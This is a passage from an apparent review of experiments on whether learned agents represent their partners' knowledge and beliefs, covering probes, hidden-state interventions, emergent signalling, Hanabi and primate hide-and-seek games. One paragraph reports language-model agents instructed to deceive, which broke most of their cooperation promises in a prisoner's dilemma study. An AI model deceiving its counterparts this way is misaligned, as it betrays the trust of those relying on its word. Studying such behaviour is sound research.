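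The probe results are harder to interpret because each probe received the average of all the agent's hidden states up to a given time. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the partner acts and 0 when it doesn't, with no memory of earlier steps. Its average would be 0.5 for a partner that waits one step between actions and 0.1 for one that waits nine. The probe could recover the partner's speed from this average even though no single hidden state contained it. Accuracy would also rise during the episode, as the average became more reliable. A probe trained on individual hidden states would show whether the agent itself had accumulated the information.

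The researchers also trained and tested the probes on the same partners. They recorded 20 episodes with each partner in each kitchen, and used 16 to train the probes and 4 to test them. A probe might therefore have learned to recognise particular partners instead of a general scale of speed. Testing the probes on partners absent from the training data would settle this. The random-number baseline is also easy to beat. Matiisen and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the agent's raw observations, which better shows what the network has added.

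Even a perfect probe would have shown only that the agent tracked its partner's ability. The partners' networks had no memory, so a partner could not keep believing something it could no longer see, and the agent had no outdated beliefs to track.

The same limit applies to the foraging and cooking agents trained with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report that these agents' internal states reveal a partner's skill and predict its next movement well above chance. But the agents were also trained to predict the next state of the environment, which depends on what the partner does, so the training encouraged the network to represent the partner's behaviour. Removing this objective clearly lowered the agents' scores with unfamiliar partners. The result supports adding a prediction objective, but gives little indication of what agents would learn from reward alone.

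### Agents that cannot see their partner

In their third experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues removed almost all of the agent's vision. These "blind" agents received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partner prepared ingredients but acted at random on a certain proportion of steps. For the test partners, that proportion was 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100 per cent, so three were nearly faultless and three were nearly useless.

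Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners.

The evidence for this conclusion is performance alone. The paper's appendix refers to videos of the agents but reports no probes of the blind agents' hidden states. A blind agent could in principle learn about its partner. If it carries a bowl to the pot and comes away without soup, the partner has probably not filled the pot. But it might equally have learned to prepare ingredients itself whatever the partner does. That policy would work tolerably well with all six test partners, and better than a policy that relied on one particular partner.

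The researchers expected the blind agents to do more of the work when their partner was erratic. Measuring the agent's share of the ingredient preparation with each partner would test this directly, but counting the total number of soups does not. Even a positive result would need a further check, because the agent could be responding to an empty pot without representing anything about who had failed to fill it.

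### Changing the hidden state

These probes, like the decoders in the perspective-taking study, do not show whether the agent uses the information they read out. Altering the hidden state tests this directly.

In the kitchen, a researcher could copy the agent's hidden state from an episode with a fast server into an episode with a partner that is fast with ingredients. An agent that relies on the copied information should start by assigning its partner to serving, then correct itself as it sees how slowly the partner serves. It should still find its way around the kitchen. A fall in the amount of soup would be much weaker evidence, since almost any damage to the network could cause one. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, a related experiment in which an agent begins an episode with the memory it had at the end of an earlier one with the same partner.

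Interventions are simplest when a designer has built the relevant representation into the network. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents with a layer trained to output named concepts, including orientation, position and strategy. Changing these values altered the agents' behaviour in ways that matched the concepts' meanings. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the same approach to find which players' information an agent relies on. In a team game with flags, overwriting one agent's estimates of orientation hurt its performance only when the estimates were for itself or one particular other player.

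Even here, the results can be hard to interpret. In the first of these studies, intervening on only some of the concepts could lower the win rate below its level with no intervention. Perhaps the altered and unaltered values together formed a state that never occurred in training. The same could happen when researchers alter an ordinary hidden state.

When representations are emergent, the researcher first has to find the right part of the state. Cao's 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, an individual's report of a small experiment, describes how this can go wrong. Two agents start at the bottom of a grid and go to goals at the ends of three corridors. Each knows only its own goal, and they lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Cao trained a probe to predict from one agent's memory which corridor the other would choose. The probe's F1 score, a measure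 of accuracy that here gives each corridor equal weight, rose from chance (0.34) at the start of the episode to 0.90 by the fifth step.

Cao then altered the agent's memory during an episode by adding the direction that the probe associated with a corridor. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next actions. The shift was larger than the one caused by a random change only for the right-hand corridor, and only by about a third. The agent's longer-term course stayed the same.

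Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor, but the rest of the network may read the information from other directions, or from many weak signals spread across the memory. The injection would then have changed something that has little effect on the policy. It's also possible that the agent never used the information, or that it used it but had no reason to change course. The agent's own goal was fixed, so a different belief about its partner's corridor might change when it enters a corridor but not its destination. The failed injection is consistent with all three explanations.

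Cao's two agents had identical network weights, so Cao warns that any decodable intent might be an artefact of the shared weights rather than an inference from observation. The weights alone couldn't have revealed the partner's goal, because it changed between episodes and was absent from the agent's input. The probe also performed at chance until the partner began to move. But an agent can use its own policy to predict a copy of itself, and this method would fail with a partner that takes a different route to the same goal. Repeating the test with independently trained partners would show how much the decoding depends on the partner resembling the agent. Cao plans to train future agents without shared weights.

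Two other groups changed hidden states and saw large effects. Ostrow, Yang and Seo, in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, trained a recurrent network to play repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The network's only inputs were its own last choice and whether it had won. It trained against 310 scripted opponents, which changed every 150 rounds. Against new, exploitable opponents, it adapted within about 20 rounds.

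A probe could identify the type of opponent with 95 per cent accuracy after 20 rounds and 100 per cent after 50. It continued to work after the network had played 450 rounds against others, so the same kind of opponent reliably led to the same kind of state. The researchers then moved the hidden state $s$ from the region for one opponent to the region for another:

$$s' = s + W^\top(\hat c - Ws).$$

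The rows of $W$ are the directions that the probe used to distinguish opponents. The state's current position along them is $Ws$, and the position for the other opponent is $\hat c$. The formula moves the state from $Ws$ to $\hat c$ along these directions and leaves the rest of it unchanged. None of these directions fed directly into the network's choice, so any effect on its play had to pass through later processing.

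After the change, the network won no more often than chance. Ostrow (2022), in *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, a conference abstract on the same work, concludes that the representation is necessary for adaptive play. This conclusion is reasonable if the change affected only information about the opponent. But random play also wins half the time in this game, so general disruption would have had the same effect. The workshop paper reports no comparison with an equally large change in a random direction. It also doesn't report whether the network began to play the strategy suited to the other opponent, which would be the clearest sign that it had mistaken one opponent for the other.

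Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. They studied mice and then trained two artificial agents, an explorer rewarded for entering new squares and a chaser rewarded for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, and the two shared no weights, which avoids Cao's confound. A classifier could detect from an agent's activity whether its partner was approaching or escaping, but it could not do so for agents trained without rewards for interaction.

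The researchers looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks. These shared patterns carried more information about the partner's behaviour than the network's activity as a whole. They then removed the ten strongest patterns from the chaser's hidden state before it chose each action, which amounts to setting $\hat c$ to zero in the notation above. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of activity at random caused no significant decline, so the loss of activity alone doesn't explain the effect.

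This is good evidence that a learned agent can use emergent information about its partner, as part (b) of the standard for belief tracking requires. But the shared patterns reflect the chaser's own behaviour as well as the explorer's, and removing them shows only that the chaser needs them, not what each one represents. A chaser that lost track of where the explorer is and which way it is moving would stop chasing effectively, even if it had never represented what the explorer wants or believes.

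## Signals sent after a partner's mistake

A chaser that has worked out where its partner is going can act on that information only by moving, but an agent that can communicate can also tell its partner something. Suppose the agent in the two-box scene can sound a buzzer, which the partner has learned to take as "the key is in box B". The partner comes in and walks past box B towards box A, and the agent sounds the buzzer. The agent seems to have concluded from this mistake that the partner doesn't know where the key is, and to have told it.

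A signal sent after a partner's mistake seems to be better evidence of belief tracking than fetching the key. Fetching gets the key to the door whatever the partner thinks, whereas a buzzer moves nothing, so it can earn reward only by changing what the partner does. However, no published study of agents trained by reward seems to report signals that follow a partner's poor move, so the pattern is hypothetical for now. Related experiments mainly show what a study of it would have to rule out.

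### When a signal is worth sending

Suppose the agent was looking at the boxes when the key moved and didn't notice whether its partner was watching. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the partner is ignorant of the key's new place. An error here means setting off for box A. An ignorant partner does this with probability 0.6, and an informed one, through carelessness, with probability 0.1. After an error, Bayes' rule gives

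$$P(\text{ignorant} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86.$$

Suppose a signal is worth 2 to the pair if the partner is ignorant and nothing if the partner is informed, since an informed partner soon corrects itself. Sounding the buzzer to send the signal subtracts 1.2 either way. If the probability of ignorance is $p$, the expected gain is $2p - 1.2$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.6. After an error, the agent gains 0.51 on average by signalling. If the partner heads for box B instead, the probability of ignorance falls to 0.31 and a signal would lose 0.58 on average.

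Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, gives a general formula for the value of a message in a team of robots. Let $b$ be the recipient's belief, $b_e$ its belief after it receives evidence $e$, and $Q(b, a)$ the return the recipient expects for the team if it takes action $a$. The evidence is worth

$$\Delta(e \mid b) = \max_a Q(b_e, a) - \max_a Q(b, a).$$

A message that is valuable to one recipient can be worthless to another. Jian plans to test robots by swapping their beliefs and making handovers fail, but the full experiments are still under way.

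A much simpler agent that signals after any error, without representing what its partner knows, would behave just like the belief tracker in this example. Errors occur in 35 per cent of episodes, so both agents earn about 0.18 more per episode than an agent that never signals. Training on reward therefore does not favour one policy over the other.

To tell a belief tracker from a reflex, an experimenter can make informed and ignorant partners err equally often. An error is then no evidence of what the partner knows, so the probability that the partner is ignorant stays at 0.5 and the belief tracker should not signal. The reflex still signals after each error and loses 0.2 each time. If the experimenter sets both error rates to 0.35, the agent sees as many errors as before, so a change in its signalling can't simply be a reaction to how common errors are.

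Intermediate error rates give a sharper prediction. If ignorant partners err 60 per cent of the time and informed ones 40 per cent, the probability that a partner who errs is ignorant is exactly 0.6. As the experimenter raises the informed partners' error rate from 10 per cent, the belief tracker should stop signalling once the rate passes 40 per cent.

The agent needs to find out how careless its partner is. Retraining it with careless partners would spoil the test, because even an agent without a partner model would learn from reward to stay silent. Instead, the agent could begin each test episode by watching its partner fetch objects that are in plain view. If the partner often goes the wrong way even then, its later walk to box A is weak evidence of ignorance.

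### Further controls

A control with equal error rates tests only whether the agent draws the right conclusion from its partner's mistake. Other controls change what the partner knows or what it needs to be told.

| Situation | Belief tracking | Signal after any error |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and ignorant partners err equally often | silent | signals |
| The agent saw its partner watch the move, but the partner heads for box A | silent | signals |
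| The agent saw that its partner was away during the move, and the partner has not yet set off | signals | silent |
| The key moved to a third box, C, while the partner was away, and the partner heads for box A | sends the signal for C | may send the signal for B |
| The partner has opened box A and found it empty, so it knows the key is in box B | silent | signals |

The third row shows that waiting for a partner's mistake before signalling can count against belief tracking, because an agent that knows its partner missed the move doesn't need to see the mistake first. People often don't wait either. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a 2026 review of research on misunderstanding, describes work by Raymond and Gill in which speakers expanded or clarified what they had said before their listeners showed any sign of misunderstanding.

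The last row is about stopping, a known difficulty for language-model agents. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) lists as one type of error an agent repeating information that it or its partner has already shared.

An agent could pass every row by tracking only what its partner knows, because the signal for box B helps both a partner that has never seen the key and one that wrongly expects it in box A. The experimenter can separate ignorance from false belief by again letting the partner enter right beside box B, so that only a misinformed partner needs the signal. Even then, a sceptic could explain the signals by a more elaborate rule about which partners were looking when, as in the dispute over chimpanzees.

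### Agents that repeat a garbled message

The closest experiment with reward-trained agents concerns mistakes in an agent's own messages. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents to exchange private information. (They do not claim that the agents are conscious.) Each agent's private state has three possible values, and the agent sees it only at the first of ten steps. At every step, the agent may send one of six tokens, for a small penalty, or stay silent. It must also choose one action that suits its own state and another that suits its partner's.

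Each agent also receives an "echo", a copy of its own last message, which noise replaces with a random token a quarter of the time. When the researchers made an agent's echo differ from the message it had chosen, its probability of speaking at the next step rose by 23 percentage points. Changing the partner's token in the same way had almost no effect.

The controls are more informative than the main result. Wu and Xiao trained other agents with feedback from unrelated episodes. This feedback had the same statistics as a real echo but no connection with the current message, and the agents learned to ignore it. In another version, both agents' tokens arrived in random order without labels. A mismatch in an agent's own token still raised its speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for a change in its partner's token.

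The researchers then tested whether speaking again helped the partner. After a forced mismatch, they let the sender produce its next message, then delivered that message, silence, or a token the same sender had used in another episode. When the mismatch came at step 2 and there was no other noise, the real message raised the partner's accuracy about the sender's state by 7.5 percentage points compared with silence and by 7.9 points compared with the unrelated token. Under ordinary noise, overt repair was much less consistent. Three of the ten training runs produced agents that often spoke again, while two produced agents that hardly ever did.

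The agents also spoke less when a repair was worth less. These are the results for forced mismatches at three different steps:

| Step of the mismatch | Increase in speaking (percentage points) | Gain in partner's accuracy over an unrelated token (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 25 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Wu and Xiao explain that by step 3 the partner usually has a stable estimate of the sender's state. That would fit an agent that stops signalling once its partner knows the state. But each agent also receives the step number as an input, so it could have learned to ignore mismatches at late steps. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could compare mismatches at the same step when earlier messages had got through and when they had not.

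A further experiment tested what the agents send. The sender's private state sometimes changed after it had already sent a message about the old one. In the cases where the researchers could distinguish the options, the sender almost always sent the token for its new state, rather than repeating its old message or copying the garbled echo. The signal therefore carried the current fact. (This comparison covers four of the five training runs and about a fifth of the observations.)

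None of this was a response to a partner's mistake, because the agents never saw each other's actions. The sender could learn from the echo what had happened to its message, without separate information about what its partner had done or believed. The agents in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) were even further from responding to a partner's mistake, because they learned to cope with noise by sending redundant information in advance. The paper leaves open when a listener should start a further exchange to clear up a problem.

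### Messages that change nothing

Signals can also follow a pattern without having any function. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's messages affect its behaviour.

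They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions. The researchers drew new rewards at random for every round, and the agents could exchange free messages before acting. One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own later action $a$:

$$\sum_{a, m} p(a, m)\,\log \frac{p(a, m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

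This measure is zero if message and action are independent. It averaged 0.202 in games with two actions per agent, so the agents appeared to announce what they were about to do.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before the other agent could see it. Speaker consistency was practically the same, at 0.198, even though the messages the agents sent could not have influenced their partners. It was still 0.171 when the researchers didn't train the message output. But when messages and actions came from separate networks, consistency fell to 0.028.

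Shared layers can make an agent signal more often after its partner's mistakes, even if it has learned nothing about the signal's effect. To choose well, a network has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A message output that reads from the same layers will then tend to vary with the action, even if its own weights are random. In the two-box scene, an agent that sees its partner head for box A may prepare to fetch the key itself. If the buzzer depends on the same internal activity, it may sound more often after the partner's errors.

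A penalty for signalling helps here, because losing 1.2 in reward would discourage an agent from sounding a useless buzzer. Wu and Xiao's agents lost reward when they sent messages, but the agents in these games did not.

Lowe and colleagues warn that a fall in reward after the channel is removed may not show that agents were communicating, since a network can fail simply because silence is an unfamiliar input. They propose measuring the causal influence of a message instead. In each game, the experimenter substitutes every possible message while holding everything else fixed, and records how the other agent's action probabilities change. This influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum, the value it takes when changing the message has no effect, in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of the games with eight.

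An observer has to compare messages with replies within each game. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best reply. Because the best reply changes from game to game, an observer who averages over games may find no relation between the message and the reply.

The equivalent test for the buzzer would replay the moment after the partner's error with and without the sound. If the partner turns round only when the buzzer sounds, the signal affects the partner. We would still learn more about the partner than about the agent, because a smoke alarm also affects people without representing what they believe.

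### Success without a shared meaning

Even a signal that reliably helps may not mean what an observer thinks it means. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), a sender sees which of two states its environment is in and sends a signal, and a receiver then chooses between two actions. The right action depends on the state. Both agents learn whether they succeeded, but the sender never sees what the receiver did. The agents take turns as sender and receiver.

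After 10,000 episodes, pairs of agents always succeeded. The researchers then asked whether the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver if it had received the same signal. In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs it nearly always would have, but in another 40 per cent it almost never would have. Suppose the first agent sends "ba" for red and the second sends "ba" for green. They can still succeed every time if each learns how the other uses the word. The first agent then sends "ba" for red but responds to it as green, and the second does the reverse.

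Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, although each agent has learned exactly how to respond to its partner. When a third agent joined these two-agent populations, the average reward reached only 80 per cent of the maximum, even after all the agents had had time to adapt. Pairs with a shared meaning recovered, but the others generally did not. Populations of three agents that had all interacted from the start rarely developed such misunderstandings and performed almost perfectly after a fourth agent joined.

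In the two-box scene, a partner that turns back when it hears the buzzer might take it to mean "the key is in B", "stop" or "go to the other box". All three meanings produce the same successful behaviour. An experimenter could tell them apart by adding a third box or by replacing the partner with one that had learned the signal from somebody else.

### Rewarding an agent for informing its partner

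Designers can also directly reward agents for informing their partners. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced policy belief learning, in which each agent has a belief module that estimates its partner's private information from the partner's past actions, and a policy module that uses this estimate to choose actions. An agent receives a bonus when its action improves the partner's belief about the agent's private information.

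If $x$ is the true information and $b(x)$ the probability the partner gives it, the bonus works out as

$$r = \log b_{\text{new}}(x) - \log b_{\text{best}}(x),$$

where $b_{\text{best}}$ is the partner's most accurate belief so far. An action that raises the partner's probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.9 earns about 0.59. Another action that leaves it at 0.9 earns nothing, so the bonus gives no further reason to inform a partner that already knows. Tian and colleagues tested the method on the bidding phase of bridge, in which partners have to convey information about their cards through bids. Agents trained with the bonus at first learned more slowly than agents without it, but eventually bid better.

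Another of their experiments has no communication channel. Only the Guide can see which of three landmarks is the Listener's goal, and both agents earn more when the Listener is closer to it. With the bonus, the Guide learned to walk to the goal and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Listener learned to ignore the Guide and wait in the middle of the three landmarks. During training, the Guide used its own belief module to estimate what the Listener would infer from the Guide's movements.

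This shows that rewarding a change in a partner's belief can produce informative behaviour, but not that such behaviour requires belief tracking after training. The Listener starts every episode without knowing its goal, so a Guide that always walks to the goal would do well without checking what the Listener believes. The policy receives the Guide's velocity, the positions of the landmarks and the goal, but no running estimate of the Listener's belief. A version in which the Listener sometimes already knew its goal, and a detour reduced the Guide's reward, would test whether the Guide informs the Listener only when it doesn't know the goal.

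### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends heavily on signals. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and must play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card.

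In Hanabi, players often read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card can be played, so that "green" also means "playable". An agent can learn this convention as a rule that connects hints with plays, so a well-timed hint isn't by itself evidence that the agent tracks its partner's beliefs.

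Conventions also make it harder to recognise a mistake. A player that has just learned a card is playable but doesn't play it may be telling its partner about something more urgent. Hu, Sokota and colleagues study "self-explaining deviations", actions that depart from normally reasonable behaviour to make a partner realise that the situation is abnormal. An agent that treated every odd move as a sign of ignorance would misread these deviations.

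Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to control how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. The agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ chose all past actions and $\pi_1$ will choose all future ones. At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random regardless of what the player knows, so its actions reveal nothing about the player's private information beyond their visible results. The agent can still learn to share facts, because it expects its partner to use them sensibly in future. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had chosen them, and so on.

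An ideal level 1 agent that sees its partner head for box A would attribute the move to a random player. Informed and ignorant random players err equally often, so the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner is ignorant would stay at 0.5, and it would keep silent. A level 2 agent would expect an informed partner to go to box B, so it would treat the error as evidence of ignorance. Comparing the two agents after the same move, a test closely related to the equal-error control, would show how much of the signalling depends on that inference. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. The two-box scene would first have to become a turn-taking game, because the method guarantees a unique policy only in such games.

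Hu and colleagues tested the method on a simpler game, in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to identify it. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, whose meaning the players have to invent, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, which loses 5 points. Agents trained by self-play invented a code for the light, and with partners they hadn't trained with, they scored or lost 10 points depending on whether their codes matched. Level 1 agents always removed the barrier and scored 5 points with any partner trained in the same way.

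In Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76. Twelve agents trained by an earlier method averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with agents from other runs, though their network also differed, so the comparison isn't exact. Agents can therefore cooperate fairly well in Hanabi, as those at level 1 did, while inferring almost nothing from one another's choices.

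Later work measured how much players read into hints beyond their literal meaning. From the hints and visible cards, an observer can calculate the exact probability that a play will fail if hints carry only their literal meaning. The "convention gap" is that predicted failure rate minus the actual one. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, report a gap of 1.57 percentage points for level 1 agents and 21.68 for level 5. For people who played on a public website, it was 26.16. The earlier paper that introduced the measure, *The Convention Gap* (2026), notes that no theorem requires the gap to rise from level to level.

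A gap can appear without a convention if a partner simply tends to hint at playable cards. The largest difference between people and level 5 agents came from hints that touch one card but prompt the partner to play another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and about 14 for the agents. People may have worked out why their partner chose such an odd hint, but many may simply have known the rule, since the players' community publishes and teaches its conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes how human players' conventions enable further reasoning about one another's beliefs and intentions, so people probably combine rules with reasoning when they play.

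Fukushima and Puphal also prevented agents from making certain kinds of play that relied on conventions. Blocking one kind lowered the score only slightly, because similar plays partly reappeared in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. Both figures exclude the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random. An agent that has lost its buzzer might likewise stand beside box B to attract its partner's attention, so a small fall in reward wouldn't show that informing the partner was unimportant.

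### Who decides when to speak

The designer may decide when language-model agents send signals. In MindForge, where such agents learn tasks in Minecraft, written rules start a conversation after an agent fails. The timing of the help is therefore no evidence that the helper noticed what its partner didn't know. Only the content of the help could be evidence of that, if it changed with the partner's particular misunderstanding.

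Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, found that messages help language-model agents resume cooperation. Their agents, all based on Gemma-3-12B, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The experimenters flipped each chosen move with probability 0.1, so a player couldn't be sure whether its opponent had defected on purpose.

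Among agents with no special instructions, the probability of returning to cooperation after both had defected was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. In one game without messages, two agents took turns retaliating, then both defected in every round until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

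These messages can correct a partner's belief about the sender's intentions, which is different from telling it a fact it has missed. The agents also send them every round, so they never decide whether a mistake calls for a message. Messages from agents without special instructions carried 0.49 bits of information about the sender's next move. Messages from agents told to deceive carried only 0.02 bits, and these agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate.

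Those figures measure what Lowe and colleagues call signalling. The increase in cooperation suggests that the agents also listened, but writing a promise may itself make a model more likely to cooperate, and agents in the silent games wrote no messages. The experimenters could separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading by letting agents write messages but delivering ones from unrelated games instead. If each message also reduced the sender's score and agents could choose silence, the experimenters could see whether an agent spoke more often after noise had flipped its move than after it had defected on purpose.

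## Fitting belief-tracking models to an agent's choices

The tests described so far depend on a few revealing choices, such as whether an agent fetches the key or sounds the buzzer. Researchers can instead record hundreds of choices in a repeated game and ask which account of the player predicts them best. They write each account as a mathematical model that uses the history of the game to assign a probability to every possible next choice. The accounts usually range from simple reward learning to reasoning about what the other player expects. The researchers then fit each model's free parameters to the recorded choices and compare how well the models predict them. This method answers Andrews's complaint that the two sides in the chimpanzee debate rarely state their hypotheses with explicit parameters.

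### Levels of reasoning in a hiding game

Many of these models differ in how many steps of reasoning about the other player they include. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the usual definition of a level-k player, where k is the number of steps. A level-0 player isn't strategic and follows something like a habit. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

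Suppose a hider puts food in its left or right hand and a seeker picks a hand. The seeker earns a point for finding the food, and the hider earns one if the seeker misses it. A level-1 seeker assumes that the hider has habits and estimates the probability $p$ that the food will be on the left. After each round it updates the estimate by

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \eta\,(a - p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the food was on the left and 0 if it was on the right, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If $p$ starts at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.2, finding out that the food was on the left raises $p$ to 0.6. Researchers call this kind of rule fictitious play.

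Real players are inconsistent, so the model turns the estimate into a probability of choosing left:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2p-1)/\beta}}.$$

Here $2p-1$ is the expected advantage of left over right, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more random. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the level-1 seeker picks left with probability 0.60.

A level-2 seeker assumes that the hider is making the same kind of estimate about the seeker. If the seeker picked left in the first round, the hider expects left with probability 0.6 and hides the food on the right with probability 0.6. The level-2 seeker therefore picks left with probability 0.4. Level 2 is the lowest level at which the seeker represents anything like a belief, in this case the hider's possibly wrong expectation about the seeker's next pick.

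The table shows which hand each kind of seeker favours after one round. A win-stay, lose-switch player repeats a choice that earned a reward and otherwise switches to the other hand.

| First round | Win-stay, lose-switch | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food on the left, seeker picked left | left | left | right | right |
| Food on the left, seeker picked right | left | left | left | right |

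The win-stay, lose-switch player ignores the hider but agrees with the level-1 seeker in both rows. A longer history can separate them. If the food is on the left five times and then on the right once, win-stay, lose-switch favours the right, while the level-1 seeker above still favours the left.

### Comparing predictions over many choices

A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the choices the player actually made. Suppose that over 100 choices one model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.60 and another gave it 0.55 (both figures are geometric means). The ratio of their likelihoods is

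$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.55}\right)^{100} \approx 6{,}000.$$

The first model is only slightly better at predicting any single choice, but the whole sequence is about 6,000 times more probable under it.

A model with more free parameters can fit better by chance, so researchers usually penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, which is commonly used, in effect divides the likelihood by $\sqrt{n}$ for each parameter, where $n$ is the number of choices. For 100 choices, that is a factor of 10. If the first model has two more parameters than the second, the likelihood ratio in its favour falls from 6,000 to 60. If it has four more, the ratio falls to 0.6, which slightly favours the simpler model.

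However, the ratio compares only the models on the list. A coin toss would give each choice a probability of 0.50, so the winner in this example leaves much unexplained. An unlisted model that typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.70 would beat it by a factor of about five million. As with a world model extracted from a policy, no number of choices could distinguish a belief-tracking model from a rule that matched its probabilities after every history.

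### Hide and seek with seven primate species

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, used this method to compare 39 lemurs, monkeys and great apes from seven species. A familiar caregiver hid a piece of food in one hand and a stone in the other, and the animal touched or pointed to a hand. An algorithm chose the hand for the food. One opponent put the food in the same hand on 65 per cent of rounds, in a random order. The other two were a level-1 and a level-2 hider, which learned from the animal's earlier choices. (The researchers call these 0-ToM and 1-ToM, one lower than the numbering used here.) Each animal was meant to play four sessions of 60 rounds against each opponent.

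On average, the animals beat the biased opponent but lost to the two learning opponents, both of which human adults had beaten in an earlier study. The scores alone couldn't show why, because a level-1 player would lose to them, but so would a more sophisticated player that mistook the caregiver for a cooperative partner. *Playing hide and seek with primates* (San‑Galli, Devaine and colleagues, 2014) compared scores from six species and found no significant difference between them. The later conclusions about species therefore rest on the fitted models.

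There were ten candidate models. The last three rows of the table each cover two models, one for a player that treats the hider as a competitor and one for a player that treats it as a cooperator.

| Candidate | What the player tracks | Counted as theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biased guessing | nothing | no |
| Win-stay, lose-switch | its last result | no |
| Reward learning | how well each hand has paid | no |
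| Level 1 | the hider's habits | no |
| Influence learning | the hider's habits, corrected for the effect of its own choices on the hider | yes |
| Level 2 | what the hider expects it to pick | yes |
| Level 3 | the same, and how sophisticated the hider is | yes |

Devaine and colleagues fitted all ten models to the choices of 35 animals, then added up the probabilities of the models that count as theory of mind. The species average ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees. It rose with brain volume (r = 0.75, p = 0.03) but not with the size of the groups the animals live in (r = −0.22). They take this as evidence against the idea that theory of mind evolved mainly to meet the demands of living in large groups. But the study covered only seven species, and brain volume did not predict this average significantly better than group size did (p = 0.07).

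For the great apes, the species with larger brains, the most common best-fitting model was cooperative influence learning, with an estimated frequency of 50 per cent. For the monkeys and lemurs, the leading models were reward learning (33 per cent) and win-stay, lose-switch (28 per cent). The earlier study had classed 26 per cent of human adults as level 2 and 59 per cent as level 3. Devaine and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of the nonhuman primates reason recursively about beliefs, and they describe this as a gap between apes and humans.

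The high figure for chimpanzees therefore probably depends on counting influence learning as theory of mind. An influence learner adjusts its prediction to account for its own last choice but doesn't estimate what the other player believes. Devaine and colleagues call it "proto-ToM" because the adjustment depends on whether the other player is competing or cooperating. That makes it at most a model of the other player's goal, so it doesn't meet the standard for belief tracking.

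The apes' choices also fitted a cooperative model, which is strange in a competitive game. Devaine and colleagues suggest that the apes misread the intentions of people who feed them every day. A player who thinks the caregiver wants to help has a reason to keep choosing the same hand, so that the caregiver can put the food there. But an animal that tends to repeat its recent choices would behave similarly. None of the ten models includes this tendency; the closest they come is a fixed preference for one hand.

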